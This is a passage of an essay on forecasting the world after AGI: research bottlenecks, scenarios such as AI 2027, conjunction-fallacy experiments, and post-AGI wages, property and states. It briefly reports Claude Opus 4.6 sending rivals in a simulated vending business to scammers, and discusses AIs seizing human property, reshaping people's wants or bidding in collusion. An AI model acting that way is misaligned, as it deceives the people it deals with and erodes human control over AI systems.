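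The drug also shows how much a slow step can matter. If AI could do nine-tenths of a project instantly but could not speed up the rest, the project would go only ten times faster. If it could do only three-tenths, as with the drug, the project would go about 1.4 times faster. So two authors with the same view of what AI can do may disagree widely about how fast the world changes, because they disagree about which steps people will still have to do.

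### What runs at machine speed

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, has an unusually exact timetable, following an invented American company called OpenBrain almost month by month. In March 2027 the company has an AI that programs better than any human, and runs 200,000 copies of it. By September it has one that is better than any human at AI research, and runs 300,000 copies at about 50 times human thinking speed. Superintelligence arrives around the end of the year.

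Programming and research planning run at machine speed in this story because software does them, and OpenBrain can copy software. Experiments are slower because they need computer chips, which OpenBrain can't copy. The 200,000 programmers therefore speed up the company's progress on algorithms only about fourfold, roughly what one would expect if a quarter of the time had been spent on work other than programming.

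Politics in the scenario stays closer to human speed. In one of the two endings, a committee of officials and company leaders votes to slow down, and the company does. In the other, superintelligent AI directs a rapid build-up of robot factories. Kokotajlo and colleagues defend this speed partly by citing the Second World War, when countries converted car factories to make weapons.

*A Medium Scenario* (Lenthall-Cleary, Gaboriault and Lopez, 2025) answers the invitation in *AI 2027* to write alternative scenarios. In its story, AI can do most office jobs by the spring of 2027, but AI research remains hard to automate because about 4% of people are still smarter than the best models. The loop in which AI speeds up its own development barely starts because the models aren't good enough at research, not because human institutions hold them back.

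Elsewhere in their story, people slow change even though the AI is capable enough. Most managers stop hiring but avoid mass firings because they fear bad publicity. Teachers' unions argue against letting AI teach children, and the process for licensing an AI to practise law becomes "mysteriously insurmountable". Long-haul trucks drive themselves but must still carry a human "driver" under outdated safety rules. Rules like these would explain why the lawyer in 2045 still has a job.

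*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a 2025 paper by the philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse, argues that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade. The number of human researchers grows slowly, while the amount of research AI can do grows very fast. Once AI does a large share of all research, the total will grow at roughly the same rate as AI research.

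MacAskill and Moorhouse are worried in large part because they expect government to remain slow. They ask readers to imagine past events happening ten times faster while people think no faster. Kennedy, Khrushchev and their advisers would have had about 31 hours to resolve the Cuban missile crisis instead of 13 days. They conclude that people should prepare for some decisions now, because there may be no time to deliberate later.

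The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor start from a similar view of institutions and reach nearly the opposite conclusion. In *AI as Normal Technology*, also from 2025, they distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into a useful product and getting people to adopt it. Methods may improve quickly, but developers need experience of real use to make a product reliable, and they can only gather it safely over time. A company with self-driving cars, for example, has to expand carefully because mistakes can kill people. Adoption takes longer still, because organisations have to rearrange their work. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their factories around them, which took decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread over decades too.

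MacAskill and Moorhouse think technology could advance faster than institutions, while Narayanan and Kapoor think it can't have much effect until institutions adopt it. Both pairs could be right about different technologies. A hospital has to choose to buy a diagnostic system, but a new weapon could endanger a country whose army hasn't adopted it.

### Can AI get around the slow steps?

Some steps would stay slow even if the thinking behind them took no time. Concrete takes time to set and cells take time to grow. A trial that checks whether patients are alive after five years takes five years. AI could run more trials side by side, or choose better drugs to test so that fewer trials fail, but neither would shorten that wait. To shorten it, researchers would need a substitute, such as a blood test or a simulation that predicts survival, and they would first have to show that it was reliable.

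Construction time is less fixed, because much of the time it takes to build a power station goes on planning, permits and waiting for contractors, and AI might shorten all of these. Robots could also work through the night and build more robots. But ordinary factories have to make the first robots, so the early stages would depend on the existing supply of machines and materials.

Law and trust depend on what people want. A parliament can pass an emergency law in days, and a government that fears falling behind a rival may stop insisting on long reviews. A company refused permission in one country can try another. New firms can also avoid slow adoption because they have no old staff to retrain, and in *A Medium Scenario* established companies that fail to adapt go bust. Narayanan and Kapoor's case is strongest where mistakes are serious, because hospitals and airlines have their own reasons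 for caution even if the law allows them to hurry. Voters might also decide that some things should take time, whatever a machine recommends.

The drug arithmetic gives a rough test of the larger claims. A century of progress in a decade is a tenfold speed-up. If research steps kept their present order, those that AI could not shorten would have to make up no more than a tenth of the total time research takes today. That looks far too optimistic for medicine. It is more plausible for mathematics or software, where researchers seldom wait for anything physical. Progress might therefore shift toward fields with few slow steps, and the mix of advances in a century's worth of progress may differ from the last century's.

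None of this makes a slow forecast biased. Narayanan and Kapoor give a reason for each delay, which anyone who disagrees can dispute. Bias is more plausible when an author assumes cheap, widely used AGI but has new drugs arrive as slowly as they do today, without mentioning trials, regulators or anything else that would explain the delay.

### Growth that stops

People can also make the opposite mistake of extending an exponential past its limits. If a company's yearly spending on computers started at $1 billion and doubled every four months, it would exceed the output of the world economy within six years. Something would have to slow the growth before then.

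As Teichman and Zamir note, exponential growth in a closed system eventually stops or flattens into an S-shaped curve. A virus, for example, spreads more slowly once most people have caught it or been vaccinated. The early part of an S-shaped curve can look like an exponential, so a good fit to past data does not show how long the growth will last. Lenthall-Cleary and colleagues open their scenario with the last Moon landing, in December 1972. People had gone from no spaceflight to walking on the Moon in little more than a decade, and anyone who extended that trend would have expected settlements on other planets long ago. In their scenario, AI progress also slows, because the easy gains from training models to reason in steps run out and tariffs make data centres more expensive.

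Forecasters who worry about limits such as a shortage of chips or electricity are not necessarily underestimating AI's growth. In another of Wagenaar's experiments, volunteers watched small squares spread exponentially across a larger one, like duckweed over a pond, and predicted when the larger square would be covered. People who underestimate exponential growth expect this to take longer than it does. Someone who underestimates the growth of AI may likewise expect a shortage to arrive later than it will.

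## Experiments on why detailed stories seem more likely

Forecasts of life after AGI often take the form of stories, with dates, companies and scenes. Every detail gives the forecast another way to be wrong. Yet psychologists have found that people often judge a story more probable when it is more detailed.

For any two events A and B,

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

because A happens every time that both happen. This is true whether or not the events have anything to do with each other. Someone who judges two events together more probable than one of them alone commits the conjunction fallacy.

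### Linda and the forecasters

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, told 142 Canadian students about a woman called Linda. She was 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and as a philosophy student she had cared about discrimination and gone on anti-nuclear demonstrations. The students judged whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. Most (85%) chose the second option, which can't be more likely than the first because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

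Tversky and Kahneman argued that people judge probability by resemblance. Linda sounds like a feminist and not much like a bank teller, so "feminist bank teller" fits her better than "bank teller" alone. When they left out her life story and described her only as a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone followed the rule.

The mistake was hard to get rid of. When 60 students could win $10 by betting on one of the two statements, 56% still picked the longer one. Even among 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% made the mistake. Doctors also made it when judging their patients' symptoms.

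The experiment closest to AI forecasting took place at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Its 115 participants were mostly professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations. The average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together.

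No forecaster contradicted himself, because each saw only one version. The two averages can't both be right, but the experiment doesn't show which was further off. Perhaps the mention of Poland led forecasters to overestimate the chance of an unlikely break. Or perhaps those who read only about the break guessed too low because they didn't think of Poland. The same doubt applies to someone who becomes more worried about AI after reading *AI 2027*. She may have been misled by the story or learned from it about a danger she had overlooked.

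### How a cause makes a story more convincing

The invasion of Poland gave the forecasters a reason for the break. To test whether such a link matters, Tversky and Kahneman told 115 students about Mr F., a man picked at random from a health survey. They asked whether it was more probable that he had had a heart attack, or that he had had a heart attack and was over 55. 58% of the students wrongly chose the second statement. In another version, given to 90 students, the second statement was that Mr F. had had a heart attack and a different man, Mr G., was over 55. Mr G.'s age can't explain Mr F.'s heart attack, and only 29% made the mistake.

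People seem to find it easier to judge how likely an effect is once its cause has happened than to judge how likely both are. Suppose there is a 10% chance that spies will steal an AI company's best model and, if they do, a 70% chance that the company will respond by skipping its safety tests. The chance of both is 7%, but the 70% comes to mind more easily.

In a version of the health survey that used percentages, students who committed the fallacy estimated on average that 45% of the men were over 55 and had had a heart attack. Other students estimated what share of the men over 55 had had one, and their average was 59%. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start near the higher figure and don't come down far enough, rather than simply confusing the two.

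Adding a motive can also make an act seem more likely. Students read about Mr P., a secretive businessman under police investigation, and ranked what the police might conclude by likelihood. When one possibility was that he had killed an employee, 23% ranked it above his being a drug addict. When the statement added that he killed the employee to stop him talking to the police, 50% ranked it higher. Tversky and Kahneman found that a motive tends to have this effect when it explains the act, seems fairly likely in itself and would not have occurred to people anyway.

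Details may also make a story seem more likely by making its events easier to imagine. Tversky and Kahneman's most direct evidence for this concerns words. In one minute, students listed an average of 6.4 seven-letter words ending in "ing", but only 2.9 with "n" as the sixth letter, although every seven-letter word ending in "ing" has "n" as its sixth letter. Other students estimated how many of each they would find in four pages of a novel. Their median estimates were 13.4 for words ending in "ing" and 4.7 for words with "n" as the sixth letter. They apparently judged how common the words were by how easily they could think of examples.

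Judging words is very different from judging futures, but one of the forecasting questions may show the same effect. Students put the chance of a flood somewhere in North America drowning more than 1,000 people in 1983 at 2.2%, and the chance of a California earthquake causing such a flood at 3.1%. The earthquake is easier to picture than a flood "somewhere", but it also supplies a cause, so we can't tell from this result which of the two raised the estimate.

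### Ten details at 90%

Suppose a scenario contains ten independent details, each with a 90% chance of being right. Most readers would accept each detail without argument, but the chance that all ten are right is about 35% (0.9^10).

If the details depend on one another, as the ones about the lawyer in 2045 do, the chance that all of them are true is the chance of the first, times the chance of the second given the first, times the chance of the third given the first two, and so on.

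Imagine that all ten details depend on whether AI progress is fast, which has an 80% chance. If it is fast, each detail has a 98% chance of being right, and if it is slow, only 58%. Each detail still has a 90% chance overall. But the chance that all ten are right is now about 65%, because they tend to be right or wrong together. If they were always all right or all wrong, the chance would be 90%.

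Details can also make one another less likely. Suppose exactly one of ten AI companies will fail, and each is equally likely to fail. Each company has a 90% chance of surviving, but a story in which all ten survive can't come true.

If ten details each have a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right can be anywhere from 0% to 90%, depending on how they are connected. A critic who multiplies the probabilities of a scenario's steps therefore has to explain how the steps are connected, and also specify what the resulting probability refers to. If a story about how superintelligence arrives by 2030 has a 35% chance of being right in every detail, the chance that superintelligence arrives by 2030 could be much higher, because it could arrive in other ways.

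### Is it only the wording?

The psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Ralph Hertwig thought that much of the conjunction fallacy came from how researchers worded the question. People may reason better about numbers of cases than about the probability of a single event. Tversky and Kahneman had already found a similar effect. When they asked students what percentage of men in the health survey had had heart attacks, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65% committed the fallacy. When they asked how many of 100 men instead, only 25% did. When Hertwig and Gigerenzer asked people how many of 200 women like Linda were bank tellers and how many were feminist bank tellers, the effect disappeared.

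Hertwig also objected to the word "and". Someone who invites "friends and colleagues" to a party doesn't mean only the colleagues who are also friends. If people read "bank tellers and active feminists" this way, they are right to give a higher number than for "bank tellers". Hertwig tested this in Munich with three groups of 30 students. Out of 1,000 women like Linda, the average estimates were 132 bank tellers, 337 "bank tellers and active feminists" and 125 "bank tellers who are active in the feminist movement". The last wording avoids the ambiguous "and", and its estimate showed no sign of the fallacy.

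Kahneman disagreed, and the two men agreed to run experiments together, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001), in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, asked separate groups of American students about 100 women like Linda. They compared "and" with "and are", as in "bank tellers and are feminists", which is clumsy but hard to misread. They also varied how many other jobs or activities each student had to consider. The average estimates were:

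| Description | One other item | No other items | Five other items, ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
| "and" | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 |
| "and are" | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 |

Asking for numbers did not remove the effect. Clearer wording removed it only when students considered one description alone. Neither Kahneman nor Hertwig had predicted this. Kahneman suggested that people who compare several descriptions rely on resemblance, while people who see only one think more carefully about what it means. Hertwig pointed out that the extra items had mainly lowered the estimate for plain bank tellers, so a researcher's choice of items could make the effect appear or vanish.

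In the middle column's experiment, students thought that about 48 in 100 women like Linda were feminists and about 21 were bank tellers. If the two were unrelated, about 10 would be both. The students' estimate for "and are" was 21.8, about the same as for bank tellers alone. They didn't break the rule, but they didn't lower their estimates for the extra condition either. A reader who judges a detailed AI scenario this way avoids the fallacy but still far overestimates how likely the scenario is.

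The effect also depends on the story. A second character, James, came from a bohemian family, and students estimated how many people like him were Republicans and how many were both Republicans and artists. His story produced no effect in the first experiment. Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021) replicated the work with 1,032 participants in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*. They found the effect for Linda but again not for James, and they found no support for Hertwig's explanation. FORRT, which tracks replications, counts the outcome as mixed. Tversky and Kahneman had warned that they designed their problems to produce the error, so the 85% does not measure how often people make it in ordinary life.

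### Detailed stories about AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, applied these findings to futurists. In *Burdensome Details* (2007), he argued that people should feel each added detail as a burden and be especially wary of the word "and". For example, if someone describes a future war fought with nanotechnology, in which China refuses to sign an arms control treaty, readers should ask how the author knows it will be China.

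Yudkowsky also suggested a way of keeping count. One can measure how hard a claim is to believe in bits, where each bit halves the probability. If there is an even chance that a president will cut support to local governments (one bit), and one chance in sixteen that he will support unwed mothers (four bits), believing both costs five bits, or one chance in 32. People tend to average the two claims when they should add them. (Adding bits is the same as multiplying probabilities, so it too requires care when the claims are connected.)

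He also argues that when an author gives good reasons for one claim in a story, such as that AI will soon write most software, readers may treat them as evidence for everything else in it. Those reasons give little support to a later scene in which a government committee votes to slow down.

Defenders of *AI 2027* point out that it gives critics definite steps to dispute. A vague prediction that AI will "transform society" is almost certain to come true in some sense, but it gives critics nothing to check. *AI 2027* also invites people to write alternative scenarios, which makes more sense if readers are meant to compare several possible futures than if they are meant to believe one. Tversky and Kahneman accepted that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but they objected to using them as the main way of judging probability.

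The economist Robin Hanson defends detail more directly. The site Bored Reading lists his May 2025 post titled "Details Avoid Bias", and he made some of the case for that view in older posts. In a 2008 post reprinted in *Our Thinking*, he argued that people think about distant futures too abstractly, becoming overconfident, relying too much on trends and theories, and neglecting details and variety. He suspected that they are quick to imagine a worldwide struggle over grand values but slow to imagine trillions of "quirky future creatures" who enjoy simple daily pleasures and are not so different from people now.

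If Hanson is right, an author who works out the details of a distant future will often make it more ordinary, and that change will correct an error. A critic who counts the familiar elements in the result would mistake the correction for bias toward the familiar.

But Hanson's argument depends on construal-level theory, the idea that people picture distant things abstractly, and the evidence on distance in time is uncertain. He was also extending experiments about things like guest lectures to the whole future of civilisation. (He granted that a bias toward seeing the future in a certain way doesn't mean the future won't be like that.)

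Three psychological studies that Hanson described in 2014 offer better support. When people rated a list of goals, they claimed to care about helping others as much as themselves, but they mostly talked about helping themselves when they described their goals in their own words. They also judged the motives in their own descriptions to be more realistic. Filling in details apparently made people less idealistic, at least about themselves. Something similar may happen to an author who imagines a government sharing out the wealth from AGI, because she has to decide what each official wants and why any of them would agree when she writes the scene.

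Yudkowsky and Hanson can both be right, because an author can learn a lot from working out a detailed story and still give the finished story a low probability. Readers are more likely to overestimate that probability, because they don't see the versions the author tried and rejected. Some details also lower a story's probability much less than others. If a company has an AI that can do a programmer's job, and enough computers, it will almost certainly run more than one copy, so adding that detail makes the story only slightly less likely. Naming the company, the month and the number of copies lowers the probability far more.

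### Do familiar details help more?

So far, these findings don't explain a bias toward the familiar, since details make *AI 2027* seem more likely by as much as they do a story about lawyers and taxis. The conjunction fallacy would contribute to that bias only if familiar details made a story seem more likely than strange details do.

There are two reasons to expect familiar details to make a story seem more likely than strange ones would. People can picture an office more easily than an institution that nobody has invented, and the experiment with words suggests that they think things are common when they come to mind easily. People may also average the probabilities of a story's parts. Suppose a reader gives AGI by 2035 a 10% chance and thinks it 90% likely that people will still work in offices that year. If she averages the two, a story with both seems 50% likely, though its chance can't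 exceed 10%. A strange detail would lower the average. But people don't always average. When Tversky and Kahneman asked 96 students about a runner, 48% thought he was more likely to both run a fast second half and finish the mile in under four minutes than to do either one, which averaging can't explain because an average can't be higher than both of the numbers in it.

The experiment with Mr P. is a reason to doubt that familiar details do more to make a story seem likely, since a motive helped most when people would not have thought of it themselves. In Istanbul, adding a dramatic rise in oil prices to a 30% fall in American oil consumption raised the forecasters' average estimate only from 0.22% to 0.36%, a smaller effect than in the question about Poland. Tversky and Kahneman similarly speculated that anyone who imagines such a fall in consumption already thinks of high prices. Readers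 also already assume that the lawyer in 2045 earns a wage, so a sentence about her salary may do very little to make her story seem more likely.

Nobody seems to have directly tested whether familiar details make an imagined future more believable than equally likely strange ones. Readers supply many of the familiar details themselves, so adding or removing sentences wouldn't be enough to test this. Researchers would have to compare a story that leaves wages and offices unmentioned with one that explicitly replaces them, and ask other people beforehand how likely each replacement is. Otherwise, readers might prefer the familiar story simply because they had good reason to think it more probable.

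## Money, wages, firms and states in accounts of the economy after AGI

Readers imagine wages and offices in stories that never mention them. Economists can do much the same when they build a model, because a model keeps perhaps ten quantities and a few equations and leaves out everything else. Jan Kulveit's *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* (February 2026) argues that the hard part is choosing what to keep. The mathematics that follows is usually right, but an economist can't tell from it whether AGI would change something she left out.

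Kulveit gives two examples. One is Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), which estimates that AI will add about 0.07 percentage points a year to growth. It's a poor example, because the estimate covers only about a decade and the model doesn't include AGI. The other is *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), in which the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel do assume that machines can do essentially all work.

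### Six things economists take for granted

Economists usually assume that only people consume. A carmaker buys steel to sell cars, and the chain of purchases ends when somebody drives one. If AIs owned capital and had goals of their own, some chains would end with an AI. The discussion under *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI* compares this with slavery. An accountant would have treated a slave's food as a cost of production, like fuel for a tractor, so renaming slaves as servants could raise measured output without anyone eating more. After AGI, output could rise sharply while people got little of it, and measured output would depend on whether statisticians counted AIs as consumers.

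They also take people's wants as given. Kulveit compares adults living among AGIs to a five-year-old with her parents, who can change what she wants to eat by explaining the consequences or getting her to try something new. If AIs could do this to adults, an economy might give people what they wanted only because AIs had shaped those wants. Kulveit thinks the law might have to protect adults' minds as it now protects children's. Economists could then no longer assume that adults choose freely.

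Most models take property rights as given. In practice, owning something often means that a government or company has recorded it in a database and that a state will use force to uphold that record. An economist who assumes secure property is therefore also assuming something about who controls that force.

Economists also assume that firms have clear boundaries. Kulveit thinks AI might make it cheaper both to manage people and to buy services on the market, which could move those boundaries. A commenter under his essay expected buying and selling to become more expensive, because AI makes fraud easier. In a simulated vending-machine business, rivals asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 for good suppliers, and it sent them to scammers. If AIs often behave like that, firms might grow, because dealing with colleagues would be safer than dealing with strangers.

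Models of competition assume that the competitors can be counted. Suppose 1,000 copies of one AI bid for a building, each for a different client. If they bid as rivals, the seller gets a competitive price. If they reason so alike that they all hold back, the seller in effect faces a single bidder. AIs may also split into new copies or merge during the sale, which would change the count.

Economists separate capital, which people own, from labour, which people do and nobody can own, though slave economies blurred this line. AGI could blur it too, because it could be cheap to copy, like a machine, and could learn and make decisions, like a worker. An economist commenting on *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI* proposes dividing inputs into physical work and information processing instead. This would group human accountants with AI and human furniture movers with robots.

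### How many of these could hold at once?

Kulveit calculates a 0.6% chance that ten assumptions all hold, giving each a 60% chance and treating them as independent. But several of them depend on whether people stay in control of AI. If people do stay in control, states will probably keep enforcing people's property rights, and people will probably still do most of the consuming.

Suppose there is a 60% chance that people keep control, and each of ten assumptions has a 95% chance of holding if they do and a 7.5% chance if they don't. Each assumption then has a 60% chance of holding overall, but the chance that all ten hold together is about 36%, roughly sixty times Kulveit's figure.

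Human control of AI wouldn't settle everything, because an AI that people control perfectly is just as easy to copy as one they don't. Some assumptions also make others less likely. For example, Kulveit criticizes some economists for expecting comparative advantage to protect human workers while also treating AI as capital that anyone can buy and replicate.

Another problem with the 0.6% is that an assumption may be crucial to one conclusion and irrelevant to another. Kulveit means the figure to cover "crucial considerations", ones that could reverse a result. But if AIs turned out to be consumers, for instance, human wages might fall just as far. A critic who wants to use his arithmetic fairly has to say which conclusion she doubts and count only the assumptions it depends on.

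### Comparative advantage when AIs can copy themselves

Comparative advantage is the standard reason for expecting people to keep earning after AGI. Seb Krier of Google DeepMind built a tool to illustrate the argument, according to *On comparative advantage and AGI*.

Suppose an AI can draft 20 contracts or answer 40 letters an hour, while a human clerk can draft one contract or answer four letters. The AI is faster at both, but a letter takes it as long as half a contract, while a letter takes the clerk only as long as a quarter of one. If there is only one AI and clients want more contracts than it can draft, its owner does better by leaving letters to the clerk. If contracts sell for $100, the owner would pay up to $50 for each letter, so the clerk could earn up to $200 an hour answering letters, compared with $100 drafting contracts.

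He pays that much because the AI's time is scarce. If anyone can start another copy of the AI for $1 an hour, competition pushes the price of a contract down toward 5 cents and the price of a letter toward 2.5 cents, which is the cost of the AI time each takes. The clerk still has a comparative advantage in letters, which still earn her twice as much as contracts would, but she now earns ten cents an hour writing them.

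Employers might not pay even that. If it takes 15 cents' worth of computing to explain an hour's work to her and check the results, no employer will hire her at any wage. Kulveit expects such costs because people would work alongside machines that think much faster and may communicate in ways no human can follow. He points out that five-year-olds are not employable today. A commenter replied that a few do work as models and child actors, because looking like a five-year-old is part of the job. Adults might similarly keep jobs that require being human.

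The fall from $200 to ten cents also overstates the clerk's loss, because contracts have become cheaper too. An hour of her work still buys two contracts, as it did at the old prices. If AI made everything she needs equally cheap, she would be no poorer. Her problem is paying for rent and food. The economist Anton Korinek expects wages to fall faster than the price of energy, and growing food takes a lot of energy.

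### Wages after AGI

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out a general version of this example. In his model, people and computers can both do any kind of work, and the amount that gets done is

X = L + Q/α

where L is human labour, Q is the computing spent on the task, and α is the computing needed to replace one unit of human labour. Once computing is plentiful, workers do the most good in the tasks where α is highest, because that is where they save the most computing. Their wage approaches α times the value of a unit of computing. An hour of the clerk's letters replaces a tenth of an hour of AI time, and an hour of her contracts only a twentieth. She therefore sticks to letters and earns a tenth of a dollar.

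This limit also applies to people whose work nobody automates, who Restrepo suggests might include judges, hotel staff and academic economists. If their wages rose above the cost of replacing them, someone would replace them.

Total wages therefore have a ceiling while computing can keep growing, so labour's share of income falls toward zero. Restrepo estimates that a human brain performs between 10^15 and 10^18 operations a second, that the world's computers now perform about 10^21, and that the computers humanity might eventually build could perform 10^54. At the low estimate, eight billion brains come to 8 × 10^24, so computing would have to grow about 8,000-fold before the ceiling on labour's share fell to half. The share approaches zero only in the very long run, so an author who gives people a large share of income soon after AGI isn't contradicting the model.

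Restrepo also finds that workers as a group would earn more than they did before AGI. If they didn't, some of them could move to a zone without AGI and produce what people produced before. He grants that this argument fails if the zone needs land or energy that the AI economy also wants. Even then, he says, people would gain from higher rents, because they own the land.

That answer depends on property rights. He lists policing and national security among the tasks that growth requires, and in his model machines end up doing most of that work. Machines would therefore largely enforce people's claims to land, and he doesn't ask whether they would continue to. He also assumes competitive markets, whereas one of Kulveit's commenters expected AI to concentrate market power, especially among hardware makers.

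Korinek draws on history to reach a similar view of wages. For most of the past, land was the scarce input, and ordinary workers produced little more than they ate. Industrial machines made labour scarce, and living standards in rich countries rose about twentyfold. If AI makes labour reproducible, he sees no economic law that would keep wages high. In one of his simulations, wages rise until machines do about 80% of tasks and then collapse. The 80% depends on the numbers he chose, but the pattern means that rising wages early in automation would be weak evidence about wages after AGI.

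Most economists who model full automation expect labour's share of income to fall toward zero. According to Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, this happens in every canonical model if automation goes far enough. The same logic explains why Italians earn less in total than the rest of the world combined.

The main doubt is whether people will pay extra for a human. Cunningham considers teachers and therapists, but notes that for 200 years people have been moving away from human service, for example from local musicians to recordings. Restrepo thinks enough computing could make up for a missing human touch. He imagines an AI therapist that knows you perfectly, never tires and is available at any hour, and doubts that many people would insist on a human.

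These economists give up the idea that most people live off their work, so they aren't keeping wages out of habit. But they describe a world in which owners, markets and governments operate much as they do now.

### Who would own the machines?

Trammell and Patel think Thomas Piketty was wrong about the past when he claimed that inequality tends to grow because the rich save more and earn better returns. A worker with two hands gets little from a third hammer, so when the rich accumulated more capital, its returns fell and wages rose. But robots don't need workers to operate them, so with full automation, returns would stay high as capital accumulated, and nothing would correct the imbalance.

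They measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same and 1 if one person has everything. It is 0.42 for American incomes and 0.75 for American wealth. Once nearly all income came from capital, the coefficient for income might reach about 0.95, compared with a record of 0.63 in South Africa in 2014. It could then keep rising, because some families would save more than others and large investors could buy into private companies that are closed to small investors.

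This requires property rights to last for generations. In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz lists this as one of several assumptions that Trammell and Patel leave unstated. Others are that people will remain the main owners of capital and will understand their investments well enough to control them. He quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who compared human property titles after superintelligence to an index card waved at the sea. Mowshowitz also sees problems whether or not AIs can own things. If they can, they will invest better than people and end up with nearly everything, but without ownership they will find it hard to trade, and property law will stop working well for anybody.

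In episode 48 of the AXRP podcast (2026), Guive Assadi argued that AIs would respect human property even if they did not need human labour. He thinks they would leave people's investments alone because seizing them could damage the capital markets that AIs themselves rely on. Other writers had argued that AIs would want to trade with people for their labour, such as maintaining data centres.

This mechanism is real, but it protects human property only if AIs can't take that property without frightening other owners. Mowshowitz points out that governments have often seized the property of a wealthy but powerless group while respecting everyone else's. AIs could do the same, since they could easily tell human owners from AI owners.

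L Rudolf L's *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* makes a stronger case that money will still matter than that its present owners will keep it. Unless a single AI plans the whole economy, many parties will trade, and they will need prices to know what is scarce. Money would also buy more than it does now. A rich investor today struggles to recognise and hire the best people, and some of them won't work for money alone. An AI system working as a researcher would not refuse on those grounds, and anyone who could afford the chips could run a copy.

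Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World Than The End Of Capitalism*, whose title is in effect an accusation of bias toward the familiar. As he restates the argument, everyone will have about equally good AI investment advice and so earn the same return, and today's fortunes will therefore keep their relative sizes forever. Trammell and Patel instead expect the gaps to widen. On either view, the wealth people hold when AGI arrives largely determines what their descendants get.

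Rudolf doubts that governments will choose to level those fortunes. He cites *The Great Leveler*, a history of inequality which found that large reductions came from total war, revolution, state collapse and pandemics. But AGI might cause any of these, so today's owners could still lose their fortunes.

### Would states still need people?

Rudolf expects states to last but to treat people differently. Since the Industrial Revolution, a strong state has needed educated workers, and it has had to listen when they went on strike. Once AI can run the economy and the army, a government could ignore its citizens without becoming weaker. It might still have a flag, borders and a tax office, so an author who put it in a post-AGI world could seem to have copied a present-day state, even though its relationship with its people had changed completely.

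Trammell and Patel are more hopeful about democracy. They argue that power can come from being able to destroy things as well as from being needed to produce them, and that AI may spread destructive power widely, for example by helping people engineer viruses. Societies might then find a safer way to give everyone enough power to demand a say. They compare this to people going to the gym when their jobs no longer keep them fit.

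A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, a work on how people could gradually lose influence, objected in a comment under the essay that engineered viruses would be a weak threat to a state that ran mostly on machines, because viruses kill people. The co-author added that if the threat did work, it would give the state a reason to want fewer people around. The objection seems right, since a government that fears its citizens may just as easily watch them more closely as listen to them.

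Korinek also keeps a working government, but changes how it raises money. Taxes on labour bring in most revenue today, so he expects governments to turn to taxing consumption and eventually the accumulation of AI capital. Trammell and Patel want a steep tax on capital, but recognise that states would struggle to collect it. A robot factory that needs no local workers can operate anywhere, including international waters or space, so governments would have to agree on a worldwide tax.

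Narrower political forecasts can also assume that today's institutions will last. *The future will be weirder than that* criticises a claim that farm lobbies would keep cultivated meat off the market after AGI, arguing that there is no obvious mechanism by which the politics of 2026 would still matter. But farm lobbies would also have AI and would use it to defend their position.

### The case for the economists

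People who own companies or run governments will have AGI before most others do, and they will want to keep their positions. Trammell and Patel note that robot soldiers could make revolts easier to put down. That is a good reason to expect some of today's powerful institutions to last, at least if their leaders can control the AI.

Money and property have also survived earlier upheavals, including the Industrial Revolution. Particular owners have done much worse. Russian landowners lost their estates after 1917 even though property survived elsewhere, and one of Rudolf's commenters observed that Roman emperors and medieval lords had also thought their positions permanent. History therefore supports the claim that people will own things after AGI much better than the claim that the heirs of today's investors will own most things. But these upheavals all took place among humans, who still needed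 one another's work.

Another defence is that a model is supposed to leave things out. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) kept losing track of the argument in Trammell and Patel's essay because so much was changing at once, and he narrowed the question. Kulveit accepts this if economists say clearly where a narrow model applies, but he objects when they present it as a forecast.

Trammell and Patel say they only want to explore what follows if Piketty's model of inequality comes true. But when Patel summarized the essay, he left out this condition and wrote that full automation will "probably" lead to ever-increasing inequality, with the descendants of today's most patient and sophisticated AI investors controlling all the galaxies. Kulveit complains about this kind of omission.

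The strongest objection to Kulveit came from a commenter who asked to see conclusions that fail. Models predict explosive growth and a shrinking labour share, and neither prediction seems to depend on whether AIs consume or can change people's preferences. Kulveit answered that he hadn't wanted to pick apart individual works. He put the probability that the central assumptions hold at around one in a hundred for Trammell's essay and one in a thousand for Acemoglu's paper, but he didn't show how he arrived at those numbers.

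The commenter is right about labour's share, which would fall toward zero whether people or AIs owned the machines. Albrecht highlights a second claim in the essay, that a global progressive tax on capital is essentially the only way to keep inequality from becoming extreme. Kulveit's criticism applies to that claim, which depends on people owning most of the capital and governments being able to tax it. Economists' conclusions about how machines will affect wages are much less vulnerable to this criticism than their advice on what governments should do.

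Standard economics allows for an unfamiliar world after AGI. When Cunningham added AGI to textbook models as extra labour, the models predicted growth without precedent in human history. Yet he describes a Forecasting Research Institute survey in which experts considered a scenario where AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, and still expected only moderate growth up to 2050. Some explained that AGI could either raise or lower output. Cunningham replies that their forecast ranges should then have been much wider. The experts may have had good reasons to expect moderate growth, such as slow adoption, but they relied on their own judgment rather than the models.

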